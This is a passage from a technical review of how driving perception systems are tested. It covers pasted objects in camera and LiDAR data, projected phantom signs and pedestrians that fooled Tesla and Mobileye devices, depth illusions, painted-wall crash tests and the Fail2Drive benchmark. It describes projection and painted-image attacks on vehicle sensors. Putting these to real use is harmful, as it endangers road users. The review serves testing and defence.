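| The original 900 | 9.3 |
| The original 900 and 900 edited images that had caused errors | 10.5 |
| The original 900 and 900 edited images chosen without that condition | 8.6 |

The gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence because the scores are low and the test set is small. Wang and Su also reused the original photographs' labels for the edited images, so the pasted objects apparently had no labels and training would have penalised the detector for finding them. This may have lowered the scores for both edited sets.

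### Tools that keep the pasted object on the road

Later tools check whether the new object could really be where they put it. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) pasted cars and pedestrians into the Cityscapes street photographs and edited the labels to match. In *MultiTest*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) criticised MetaOD for leaving cars in mid-air. Their tool inserts computer models of cars into KITTI camera images and LiDAR scans together.

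| Constraint | MetaOD | Woodlief and colleagues | MultiTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground contact | No check | Lower left corner of the box must be on the road | Car stands on a surface built from the road's LiDAR points |
| Size against distance | Average size of similar objects | Same place in the image as in the source photograph, with a similar vanishing point | Rendered at its distance with the real camera's settings |
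| Collision | No overlap in the image | No check | Car's 3D box must contain no existing points |
| Occlusion | Avoided | New object covers whatever is behind it in the image, even if that is nearer | New car covers only what is farther away |
| Light | No check | Brightness within about 2 percent of the area it covers | A network adjusts the colours |
| Agreement between sensors | Camera only | Camera only | Same car and pose for both sensors |

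A flat plane fitted to the LiDAR points can include pavements and central reservations. MultiTest therefore uses a network to pick out the road points and builds a surface from those alone.

For the LiDAR scan, the program traces each beam to the first surface it meets. In effect, if a beam used to return from distance $r$ and meets the new car at distance $r_{\text{car}}$, its new range is

$$r' = \min(r,\, r_{\text{car}})$$

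A beam that used to return from a wall 30 metres away now stops at a new car 12 metres away, but a beam already blocked by a cyclist 8 metres away doesn't change. The cars moved by Sun and colleagues, described in the previous section, broke this rule because the points behind them stayed in the scan.

Real LiDAR scans contain multiple echoes and spurious points, which *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023) lists among the features that simulated LiDAR has to reproduce. MultiTest adds random noise and drops some points.

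MultiTest also has a stricter relation than MetaOD. The detector must find the new car and everything it found before, except objects that are more than 90 percent hidden by the new car. After each insertion, the program keeps the scene only if the insertion raises a score for missed, phantom and badly placed boxes, which gives more weight to missed objects and phantoms near the vehicle.

Gao and colleagues used MultiTest to test three detectors that combine camera and LiDAR and two that use one sensor. The tests, generated from 200 scenes, caused an average of 108 missed cars per system in 3D detection. MetaOD combined with a similar LiDAR tool caused no more than 23 for any system. So images that respect physical constraints can still expose many errors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints, though, because MultiTest inserted up to three cars per scene and MetaOD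 only one.

Retraining the detectors on some of the scenes MultiTest generated raised average precision on the rest from 69.1 to 86.2. This improvement may not carry over to real recordings.

### How many failures come from bad images?

Woodlief and colleagues ran 150,000 edited images through five segmentation systems, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They counted a failure when the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point. They found 1,210 failures, caused by 884 of the images (about 0.6 percent). Added cars caused 877 failures, added pedestrians 280 and repainted cars 53. In one case, an added car hid part of a lorry, and the system EfficientPS labelled some of the rest of the lorry as a building.

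The three researchers then reviewed every failure with a drop of five points or more and a tenth of the smaller ones. If any of them thought the image was unrealistic, they counted the failure as a false alarm. For drops of one to five points, the false-alarm rate ranged from 11 to 43 percent across the systems. For drops of five to ten points, it was between 47 and 75 percent for four systems and zero for the fifth. In those four systems, larger failures more often came from unrealistic images, so a team that reviews the most severe failures first will see many false alarms.

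Common problems were wrong perspective, mismatched lighting, and overlapping objects, such as a car pasted over a person walking a dog. The tool also adds no shadows, which could strongly affect a network like MonoDepth that relies on the dark edge under a car. Generative image editors may be able to add these shadows. Song and colleagues found 91 studies that use generative AI to test driving systems.

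Woodlief and colleagues tried to automate the review by training a classifier on about 48,000 images. The classifier learned to distinguish edited images from originals, but not realistic edits from unrealistic ones.

*Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems* (Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum, 2023) alters real scans while following a set of realism rules. It reports generating more than 50,000 tests for five systems and describes the false-alarm rate as low.

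### Is a failure on an impossible image a fault?

Calling these cases false alarms assumes that a failure on an impossible image does not count. Woodlief and colleagues say that a sensor reading conforms to the world if some real arrangement of objects could have produced it. They argue that if no arrangement could, a failure on that reading probably would not occur on the road. Fixing the failure would then waste effort, and the fix could do harm, as Wang and Su's drop to 8.6 suggests.

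Physically impossible images can reveal shortcuts, as the fridge without a shadow did for MonoDepth. But when a detector misses a cyclist next to a floating car, the cause may be the car's cut edges, its closeness to the cyclist or a busier picture. To find out whether floating matters, a tester could paste the same car into two copies of the image, once on the road and once in the air, at the same distance from the cyclist in the image. If the detector misses the cyclist equally often in both cases, the floating doesn't matter. Gao and colleagues built a version of MultiTest that places cars without physical checks, but they used it only to compare realism.

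Retraining can also test this answer, because if training on unrealistic images improves results on realistic ones, the failures were somewhat relevant to real driving. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) further trained a segmentation network on images with noise, false colours and similar changes. Its average IoU rose from 0.385 to 0.650 in simulated rain and from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog. But the extra images also showed a street new to the network, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on unaltered images of that street. Results in clear weather also improved, from 0.663 to 0.718, so some of the gain may have come from the new scenery.

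Another defence of physically implausible test inputs is that sensors and attackers can produce them, but this works only for violations where the tester can name a cause. A mirror can put a phantom car into a LiDAR scan, and a cloudy sky can remove a car's shadow, so an image that a reviewer rejects for a missing shadow may be possible. It is hard to think of anything that would put a solid car in the same place as a person and a dog.

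The required response may also be correct whether or not the image is physically possible. Wang and Su roughly agree, saying that realism does not directly affect whether metamorphic testing works, although it makes the errors found more useful. This is convincing for their relation, because the cyclist's pixels are unchanged and a floating car nearby is no reason to stop reporting a cyclist. It is less convincing for MultiTest's relation, which also requires the detector to find the new car. If that car floated, the right response would depend on the choice between the two rules in the first section. The argument also doesn't help when the pasted object covers someone, because the correct label may then be unclear.

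If a detector stops detecting a cyclist when a car is pasted beside them, that is a fault even if the car could not physically be there. Whether it is worth fixing depends on how often it also happens in physically possible scenes. A team could repeat each failed test with the pasted object in a valid position and first work on the failures that remain.

### From a wrong label to a failed drive

A perception fault also matters more if it changes how the vehicle drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested both perception and driving with the same kinds of image change. They collected 38 categories of change from earlier work and kept 32. They required only that an image remain usable for driving, a looser validity rule than that of Woodlief and colleagues. They removed mirrored and rotated roads but kept zigzag lines drawn across the image.

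The component-level test measured the segmentation network SegFormer on rendered street images. The test of the whole driving function used DAVE-2, a network that turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. DAVE-2 drove ten roads in two simulators, with each change applied at five strengths. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

| Change to the image | Segmentation IoU | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
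|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Two image regions blended together | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Artificial snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Stronger colours | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Scattered pixels damaged segmentation as much as any other change, but they caused only two failures in 100 drives. Snow hardly affected segmentation, but with it the car left the road in 35 of 50 drives in the Udacity simulator.

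The table compares SegFormer and DAVE-2, two separate models that do different jobs. DAVE-2 does not use SegFormer's output, so the results do not show that segmentation errors are harmless. They do show that one model's weaknesses are a poor guide to another's. Results for snow and stronger colours differ even between the two versions of DAVE-2, each trained in its own simulator.

Testers can trace a lost bounding box to a collision only in a system whose planner uses the box. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) look for perception failures while a complete multi-module system drives in simulation. Many researchers still test the modules separately. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 40 studies of camera perception and 17 of LiDAR perception, compared with 37 of complete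 driving systems.

Pasted objects are harder to use in such a test. A planner reacts over many frames, and a tracker may fill the gap when a box disappears for only one frame. The tester would have to insert the car into every frame, on a path that a real car could follow. Gao and colleagues leave this to future work.

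## Flat pictures taken for solid objects

When a tester lays or hangs a picture in a real street, the vehicle's sensors record it throughout the approach. To add a van to a driving video, the tester has to draw it into every frame.

### How a picture differs from a solid object

Suppose a billboard 20 metres ahead shows a pedestrian in front of a house. In a single frame, the printed pedestrian may match a real one in colour, outline and size. The difference appears when the car moves. A point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears $x = fX/Z$ pixels from the centre of the image. If the car drives $\Delta$ metres forward, that distance grows by the factor

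$$\frac{x'}{x} = \frac{Z}{Z-\Delta}$$

When a car drives one metre forward, a real pedestrian who was 20 metres ahead looks 5.3 percent larger, and a real house that was 40 metres ahead looks 2.6 percent larger. This effect of movement is called parallax. If the same scene is pictured on a billboard 20 metres ahead, the pedestrian and the house both look 5.3 percent larger, because they are the same distance from the car.

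Laser range measurements distinguish a flat picture from a solid object more directly. If a LiDAR mounted 2 metres above the road aims a beam at a real pedestrian's chest, 1 metre up and 20 metres away, the beam stops at the pedestrian. If the pedestrian is only an image on the asphalt, the beam continues and reaches the road 40 metres away. The surface can also show through a projected image, as when a wall's mortar lines run across a projected face.

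Checking for flatness misses some fakes, because real road signs and lane markings are flat too. Parallax can still distinguish a real sign from one shown on a wall, since a real sign usually stands some distance in front of its background. A projected lane marking lies on the road surface, as paint does, so there is little to check besides its brightness and position.

### What two commercial systems did in 2020

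*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the Tesla Model X's Autopilot and the Mobileye 630, with projected images and digital billboards. The Mobileye 630 is a windscreen camera with a small display that warns the driver but does not control the car.

The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, slowing from 29 to 23 km/h. It also stopped in the middle of a road when a stop sign appeared for a fraction of a second in a billboard advertisement. The Mobileye reported projected road signs as real. Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020) describes another test, in which projected lane lines made the Tesla veer toward oncoming traffic.

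Tesla declined to comment on the findings because some of the tests used an experimental stop-sign function, which changed the car's configuration. The billboard result is therefore weaker evidence about the cars customers drove, but the change does not explain why the car braked for a pedestrian.

The Model X carried radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which should detect a projected pedestrian. *Demo*, a short follow-up by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), reports that the car treated the picture as real despite the conflict between its sensors. The researchers suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy. Slowing down for the projected pedestrian may have been right by the one-in-eleven threshold from the first section, but a full stop for a sign that vanishes at once is harder to defend.

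### A committee of four small networks

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues also built a check called GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. After a detector finds a road sign, four small networks each examine a different aspect of it:

| Network | Input | What can reveal a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign blanked out | A place where no sign would stand |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Leaves or bricks showing through |
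| Light | The brightness of each pixel | More light than a painted sign reflects |
| Depth | The movement of pixels between two frames | A sign that moves together with the wall behind it |

The networks do not cast simple yes-or-no votes. Each passes on the list of numbers $e$ from its second-to-last layer, and a fifth network $h$ combines the four lists into one score:

$$p = h(e_C, e_S, e_L, e_D)$$

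The check flags the sign as a projection if $p$ exceeds a threshold. Combining the lists lets weak evidence from two networks add up, whereas a majority vote would discard it. In about 90 percent of the test images, the output of at least one of the four networks contradicted the others.

The training videos came from night drives through a city, with and without projected signs. The researchers used 40 kinds of projected sign on nine surfaces and kept some surfaces out of the training set. They then set the threshold so that the check rejected no real sign in the test set. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), their patent application, lists the share of projected signs that different combinations found at that setting:

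| Networks used | Projected signs found |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |
| One ordinary network for the whole task | 90.6% |

The surface network alone found 79.6 percent of the projections, but adding the light network reduced this to zero, probably because no false alarms were allowed. If a single real sign gets a very high score, the threshold has to rise above it, and every projection with a lower score is missed. One odd image can therefore determine a whole row of results, so the differences between 99.0 and 99.4 percent mean little. The depth network's contribution looks more dependable, since every combination that paired it with the surface or light network found at least 98.5 percent.

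The advantage over one ordinary network is also uncertain, because the researchers have elsewhere reported 97.6 percent for that network instead of 90.6.

The absence of false alarms in the test does not show that the check is safe. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate as high as about one in 1,700, at 95 percent confidence, and a car that ignored real stop signs that often would be dangerous. The evidence is weaker still because many of the images were frames from the same videos and the researchers chose the threshold on the test images themselves. The check took only 1.2 milliseconds per sign, but the results cover only signs, not the projected pedestrian that made the Tesla brake.

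### A road sign on leaves

Two later studies tested which cues the Mobileye 630 PRO used. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), Nassi, Nassi and colleagues found that it rejected projected signs with the wrong shape but accepted signs in the wrong colours. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), Nassi, Shams and colleagues drove a car with the device toward a tree at about 25 km/h while projecting road signs onto its leaves. The Mobileye reported the projections as real signs.

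In the test, a sign's shape outweighed its odd position and leafy surface. The researchers concluded that the device recognises signs by shape and ignores context, but the test does not rule out some influence from context.

An ordinary advertisement can cause the same error. The team stuck a lottery advertisement to the back of a car, and the Mobileye read the 50 printed in the original advertisement as a speed limit of 50 km/h. They also mention a Tesla that took a Burger King sign for a stop sign and another that took the moon for a yellow traffic light. These cases give engineers a reason to test flat pictures even if they do not expect an attack. A wrong speed limit is a minor fault in a device that only informs the driver, but it could cause braking or acceleration in a car that adjusts its speed to signs.

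### Newer detectors in simulation

These results are for products from 2022 or earlier, so they don't show how current cars would respond. Later work citing *Phantom of the ADAS* includes two more detectors of projected images, PhaDe and DeGhost, both from 2024.

In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tested four object detectors in the driving simulator CARLA with flat road paintings that look like solid objects to an approaching camera. Each detector reached an acceptance rate of 100 percent at some distance between 6 and 9 metres. At 30 to 40 miles per hour, those distances leave about half a second to react.

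RetinaNet appeared the most resistant, with acceptance rates below 70 percent at other distances. But it also recognised only 65 to 75 percent of ordinary objects, compared with 85 to 95 percent for the other three. A detector that misses many real cars will also miss some pictures of cars, so acceptance rates should be read alongside detection rates for real objects. All four are general-purpose research models that use only camera images, without laser range measurements that could show that a picture is flat.

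### Street paintings and invented depth

A depth network can mistake a flat painting for a pit or a block in its map of the road. This differs from the error of a detector that draws a box around a painted car, because the detector has at least recognised what the painting shows. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street paintings, murals and large advertisements that create an impression of depth. About 80 percent show outdoor scenes, and about 40 percent include real people or objects on or near the illusion.

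The researchers marked each illusion by hand, drew separate outlines where it covered several surfaces, and excluded any real objects inside it. The marked surfaces are flat or gently curved, so testers can detect false depth without measuring the true distances. They also took four random crops from each photograph, giving 1,872 pairs of full and cropped views. Cropping removes surroundings that might reveal the flat surface, such as a kerb or the horizon, but doesn't change the surface itself, so the pairs serve as an invariance test.

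Their scores use second differences, which measure how sharply a depth map bends. For three neighbouring pixels with values $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the second difference is $q_1 - 2q_2 + q_3$. It is zero if the values change at a constant rate. Let $t$ be the sum of the largest tenth of these values, ignoring their signs, inside the marked region. Each pair of views gives a vector $\mathbf{t}_i = (t_{\text{full}}, t_{\text{crop}})$, and the deviation score for invented depth is

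$$\text{DCS} = \|\bar{\mathbf{t}}\| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\mathbf{t}_i\|$$

If every photograph scored 300 in full and 400 when cropped, each vector would have length 500 and the DCS would be 1,000. The confusion score measures how much the bending changes between the views. With $\mu$ as the average second difference, after leaving out the smallest tenth, it is

$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(|\bar\mu_{\text{full}} - \bar\mu_{\text{crop}}| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\mu_{\text{full},i} - \mu_{\text{crop},i}|\right)$$

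To check that the scores respond to the illusion, Nguyen and colleagues used an image editor to remove the paintings from four scenes. The DCS was 861 with the paintings and 54 without them. Adding noise to the edited images raised the score only to 65.

| Model | DCS (invented depth) | CCS × 1,000 (instability) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything, large | 495 | 0.60 |
| ZoeDepth | 589 | 1.51 |
| Depth Pro | 649 | 1.60 |
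| MiDaS | 670 | 0.92 |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 995 | 1.47 |
| Depth Anything V2, large, outdoor version | 1,085 | 3.92 |
| Marigold | 1,427 | 4.70 |
| DepthFM | 2,083 | 10.13 |
| Depth Anything V2, large, after correction | 59 | 0.19 |

Depth Anything V2 scored about twice as high as its predecessor. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to its sharper output, which shows the edges of a nonexistent pit more crisply. Cropping the images tended to increase the bending for the Depth Anything models, so the surroundings had helped to keep the predicted surface flat.

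The ranking needs some caution because a model that outputs distance could get a worse score than one that outputs inverse distance, even if both are right. On a flat road, inverse distance changes at a constant rate from one image row to the next, but distance does not. With the KITTI camera, road points 60, 70 and 80 pixels below the horizon are 19.8, 17.0 and 14.9 metres away, so their second difference is about 0.7 metres even though the road is flat. The researchers also rescale the values inside each region before computing the score, so the DCS measures the shape of the invented relief and not its size in metres.

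A low score does not guarantee a correct depth map either. One outdoor version of Depth Anything V2 often replaced the painting with a patch at a constant distance, like a wall across the road. Because the patch is flat, it hardly raises the DCS, but a car would brake for it.

### Training a network to keep the surface flat

Nguyen and colleagues corrected Depth Anything V2 by adding about 4 million trainable parameters and leaving the original weights unchanged. An unmodified copy of the network, the teacher, supplied the reference depths. In simplified form, the training penalty is

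$$\mathcal{L} = \overline{|\nabla^2 s|}_{\text{in}} + 0.4\,\overline{|s-\pi|}_{\text{in}} + \overline{|s-t|}_{\text{out}}$$

where $s$ is the new network's depth map, $t$ the teacher's and $\pi$ a plane fitted to the teacher's depths just outside the illusion. The bars mark averages inside or outside the marked region. The first term penalises bending, the second pulls the illusion toward the surrounding surface, and the third preserves the rest of the scene. The full version can blend several planes, so it can approximate a curved wall.

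Training took one pass through the data on a single graphics processor, and the corrected network runs as fast as the original. Its DCS fell by 94 percent, almost to its level on scenes without paintings. Part of that drop was to be expected, because the training penalised nearly the same quantity that DCS measures.

The comparison with simpler training methods shows that DCS can be misleading on its own. Retraining the whole encoder, the part of the network that analyses the image, gave an even lower DCS of 28. But on DA-2K, a benchmark for judging which of two points is nearer, this version was right only 58.5 percent of the time, not far above guessing. The proposed correction scored 96.1 percent, about one point less than a version trained without the flattening terms.

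A more serious problem could arise on roads, where a network that has learned to treat patterned ground as flat might miss a real pothole, kerb or speed bump. Nguyen and colleagues did not test these hazards. The corrected network still failed on a painted cube that seemed to stick out strongly and on a distant, photorealistic scene.

### One camera against two

Measured distances provide an independent test of the correction. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of almost 3,000 scenes with five types of illusion: paintings on walls or floors, printed pictures, videos replayed on screens, holograms and mirrors. The training set has 178,912 frames, mostly from web videos. The 617 test frames come from 72 real scenes, recorded with a stereo camera and a laser depth camera, and include no holograms or mirrors.

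The web videos had no measured depth, so the researchers used the flatness constraint to correct estimates from Depth Anything V2. A stereo camera with lenses $B$ metres apart sees a point at distance $Z$ shifted between its two images by the disparity $d = fB/Z$. Dividing the equation of a plane in space by $Z$ shows that the disparities on that plane satisfy

$$\alpha u + \beta v + \delta d + \gamma = 0$$

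where $u$ and $v$ are the pixel's column and row. The researchers marked a part of the same surface that the illusion did not cover, fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ to it, and used the equation to fill in the illusion. To keep bad points from spoiling the fit, the program repeatedly drew a plane through three random points and kept the one that agreed with the most others.

These are the results on the test frames, with the corrected network from Nguyen and colleagues added:

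| Method | Images used | Average disparity error | Pixels wrong by more than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One | 5.81 px | 61.5% |
| Depth Anything V2, corrected | One | 1.75 px | 26.7% |
| DUSt3R | Several | 6.74 px | 52.9% |
| VGGT | Several | 6.16 px | 53.3% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Two | 1.62 px | 24.3% |
| Selective-RAFT | Two | 1.58 px | 23.5% |
| Fusion by Yao and colleagues | Two | 1.77 px | 26.7% |

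Stereo matching did well because it finds the same spot of paint in both images and calculates the spot's distance from how far it shifts between them. A detailed painting helps by giving the program more spots to match. The corrected single-camera network came close to stereo, but only after the testers had fitted its output to the true distances with one scale factor and one offset. A vehicle on the road would have to get that scale factor from another source.

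DUSt3R and VGGT can compare several views, but on average they did no better than Depth Anything V2 did with one view. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias toward single-image cues. The LiDAR detectors that hardly used their extra front-view input had a similar problem.

The proposed fusion combines stereo matching with Depth Anything V2. A vision-language model receives the photograph and both depth maps, with prompts about materials such as glass and mirrors. Its output helps estimate where the stereo result is reliable. In those places, the program scales and shifts the single-image map to fit the stereo distances, and a final network merges the two.

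On paintings, pictures and screens, this method was no better than plain stereo. It was more useful on Booster, a dataset with many shiny and transparent objects, where its error exceeded two pixels at 13.8 percent of pixels, compared with 17.6 percent for RAFT-Stereo. Stereo matching struggles with such objects because both cameras may see the reflection in a mirror instead of the mirror's surface. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the fusion needs a lot of computation because it uses a vision-language model.

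### Where to put the flatness constraint

A separate check such as GhostBusters leaves the detector unchanged and adds a warning to its output, so the planner can brake gently. But the check needs examples of fakes, and it may miss an unfamiliar kind of picture.

A training loss adds no equipment or delay, but the planner receives a smooth road with no sign that the camera image suggested a pit. If the network has flattened a real pothole, nothing later in the system can recover it from that depth map. The loss is therefore a poor safeguard on its own, though it could reduce the number of false obstacles that a separate check has to examine.

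A second camera or a LiDAR measures the surface, so it needs no examples of illusions. How well stereo works depends on where the picture is. With two cameras half a metre apart and KITTI's focal length, the chest of a real pedestrian 20 metres away has a disparity of 18 pixels, while the road behind it, 40 metres away, has 9. A picture on the road has the road's disparity, so it is easy to detect. A picture on an upright wall is harder to detect because a real person might be standing just in front of the wall. The disparities of the wall and a person half a metre in front of it differ by 1.9 pixels when the wall is 10 metres away, but by only 0.11 pixels at 40 metres. Stereo would probably miss the difference at 40 metres, so a vehicle would need a LiDAR or would have to wait until it came closer.

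Any of these methods must also still detect real people who stand in front of pictures. The photographs in *The 3D Mirage* that show real people on the paintings would suit such a test. A tester could pair each one with a photograph of the same painting without the person. To pass, the system would have to report flat ground under the painting in both photographs and the person in the first.

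## A wall printed with a picture of the road

The projected pedestrians and painted pits in the previous section caused camera-based systems to detect obstacles that weren't there. A large enough picture can also hide a real obstacle. If a wall across the road is printed with a photograph of the road behind it, the camera records open asphalt, but the system must stop. The tests in this section are closed-loop, which means the system drives and its actions change what its sensors record next, so a failure is usually a collision.

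### A foam wall and three Teslas

In March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, set up a foam wall painted to match the road and sky behind it. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* reported that a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through it at 40 mph. A Lexus test vehicle with LiDAR stopped. Rober explained that a LiDAR's point cloud contains the wall whatever is painted on it.

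The outline of a painted road gives little away. Suppose the road is straight and flat, and the painted edges start at the real edges and meet at the height of the camera. They then line up with the real edges from any distance, because a point on the wall at camera height always falls on the horizon. Parallax does reveal the wall: as the car goes from 40 metres away to 20, the painted scene doubles in size, while a real tree 20 metres behind the wall would look only 1.5 times as large. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a car that brakes hard, at 8 m/s², needs

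$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{17.9^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 20 \text{ m}$$

to stop, so the Tesla had to detect the wall before it was that close.

Some Tesla supporters objected that Autopilot had not been on. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* replied that the footage shows it on during the approach and switching off a fraction of a second before the impact. Automatic emergency braking did not intervene either. Autopilot had switched off late in earlier crashes too. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reviewed 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles and found that Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact on average. This timing matters for liability, but hardly for a perception test. A car at 40 mph covers 18 metres in a second, so it was already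 too late to stop when Autopilot switched off, whoever or whatever caused it.

*YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* (George, 2025) lists two other objections, that Rober used multiple takes and that Luminar, the LiDAR company that supplied the Lexus, promoted the video. Critics also faulted Rober for not using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system. Brad Templeton (2025), who writes about automated cars, argued that nobody should expect a system like Autopilot to handle such a wall, and that Rober should have tested the state of the art.

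Later that month Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner, repeated the test with FSD on a closed course. His wall had a truck behind it, so he could not let the car drive through. According to *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025), Paul's 2022 Model Y did not detect the wall on any attempt, and he had to brake himself. When he crept forward, the display showed the wall only once the car was almost touching it, Futurism reported. Carscoops adds that the parking sensors may have been responsible for that detection. A Cybertruck showed the wall on its display early and stopped by itself every time.

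According to CBT News, the Model Y ran FSD 12.5.4.2 on Tesla's older computer, and the Cybertruck ran FSD 13.2.8 on the newer one. The Cybertruck's cameras also captured more detail, so we can't tell from the retest which of these changes made the difference. The vehicle's height could matter too. If the camera is 20 centimetres higher than the point where the painted road edges meet, then at 20 metres from the wall, with KITTI's focal length, the edges meet about 7 pixels too low in the image and the road appears to bend at the wall. Nobody measured this in Paul's test. Both tests are also out of date, since Tesla began rolling out FSD 14.3 in 2026, according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*.

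One collision proves that a failure can happen, but says very little about how often. At 95 percent confidence, one collision in one run is compatible with any failure rate above 5 percent, and one stop in one run with any rate below 95 percent. After $n$ stops in a row, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 14 percent for 20 stops. These bounds assume that the tester publishes every run.

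Neither man appears to have driven at the same wall without the picture, and more runs would not make up for that missing control. Rober's Tesla had braked for a child-sized dummy earlier in the video, so it could stop for some obstacles. But if it would also have hit a plain white wall, the picture was not the reason for the crash.

### One hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (April 2026) has both controls and repeated runs. Researchers in Tübingen built 200 short routes, 219 metres long on average, in the CARLA driving simulator. The routes form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses only standard CARLA situations and the other adds something new. There are 17 classes of new scenario in four groups:

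| Group | Scenarios | Correct response | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Construction site beside the road or in the opposite lane; printed images; objects that leave room to pass; crowds on the pavement | Drive on | −4.4% |
| Visual, steering | Oddly parked cars; rearranged construction sites; unfamiliar obstacles | Go round | −33.6% |
| Visual, braking | Animals crossing; defaced stop signs; a leader braking without lights; an ordinary car taking the right of way; a pedestrian emerging from behind an unfamiliar object | Slow down or stop | −7.2% |
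| Behaviour | Pedestrians walking in the lane; a pedestrian crossing at a construction site; a fully blocked road; a wall | Follow, yield or wait | −53.6% |

The last column averages the four learned models that drove the ordinary routes reliably. Its score combines two measures. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the usual CARLA factors, including 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle and 0.65 for a static object. The success rate, as *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) defines it, is the percentage of routes completed successfully. A collision rules out success. The combined score is the harmonic mean

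$$\text{HM} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{DS} \cdot \text{SR}}{\text{DS} + \text{SR}}$$

If a car finishes every route but hits one static object on each, its driving score is 65 and its success rate is zero, so the harmonic mean of the two is zero.

The researchers ran seven learned models with three random seeds each. The table also includes five later results that *BLUE* reports.

| Model | Input | Success, ordinary routes | Success, altered routes | Relative change | HM, altered routes |
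|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | 27.5 |
| UniAD | Cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | 33.9 |
| Orion | Cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | 61.5 |
| SimLingo | Camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | 64.8 |
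| *Later:* BLUE | Camera | 84.0% | 59.0% | −29.8% | 65.6 |
| *Later:* AlignDrive | Cameras | 75.7% | 62.7% | −17.2% | 65.5 |
| *Later:* BevAD | Cameras | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.6% | 74.9 |
| *Later:* TFv6 | Camera and LiDAR | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.3% | 74.8 |
| *Later:* BridgeDrive | Camera and LiDAR | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% | 78.3 |
| Rule-based expert | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | 94.6 |

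For SimLingo, the relative change is $100 \times (55.0 - 79.3)/79.3 = -30.6$ percent. The original seven average −22.8 percent, an absolute drop of 15 percentage points. BridgeDrive succeeds on far more altered routes than any of the seven, but its relative drop is close to their average. Much of its advantage therefore comes from driving better in general.

Relative changes can also make a weak model's improvement look large. UniAD's harmonic mean in the steering group rose by 84 percent, but only from about 7 to 13.

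### Five walls and no successful run

The Wall scenario has five cases. Four show a photograph of a road and the fifth shows bricks. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds, after which the simulator removes the wall and the car can finish the route.

On the same roads without a wall, HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 all had a harmonic mean of around 100. With the wall, all four scored zero, meaning that none had a successful run. Each model had 15 runs, with three seeds for each of five cases. If the runs were independent, 15 failures would put the true success rate below about 18 percent, but five locations are too few to represent walls in general.

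In one run, SimLingo planned its path along the photographed road and correctly identified a vehicle in the picture. In another, it reacted to the wall, tried to change lanes around it and crashed. Both runs count as failures, but only the first suggests that the picture misled the model.

The photograph cannot explain the whole result, because no model succeeded at the brick wall either. PlanT 2.0 also had no picture to misread, since it has no camera and gets the positions of objects directly from the simulator. The wall might have been missing from its list of objects, but PlanT had similar trouble with obstacles that were definitely on the list.

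### Roads blocked by trucks and hay bales

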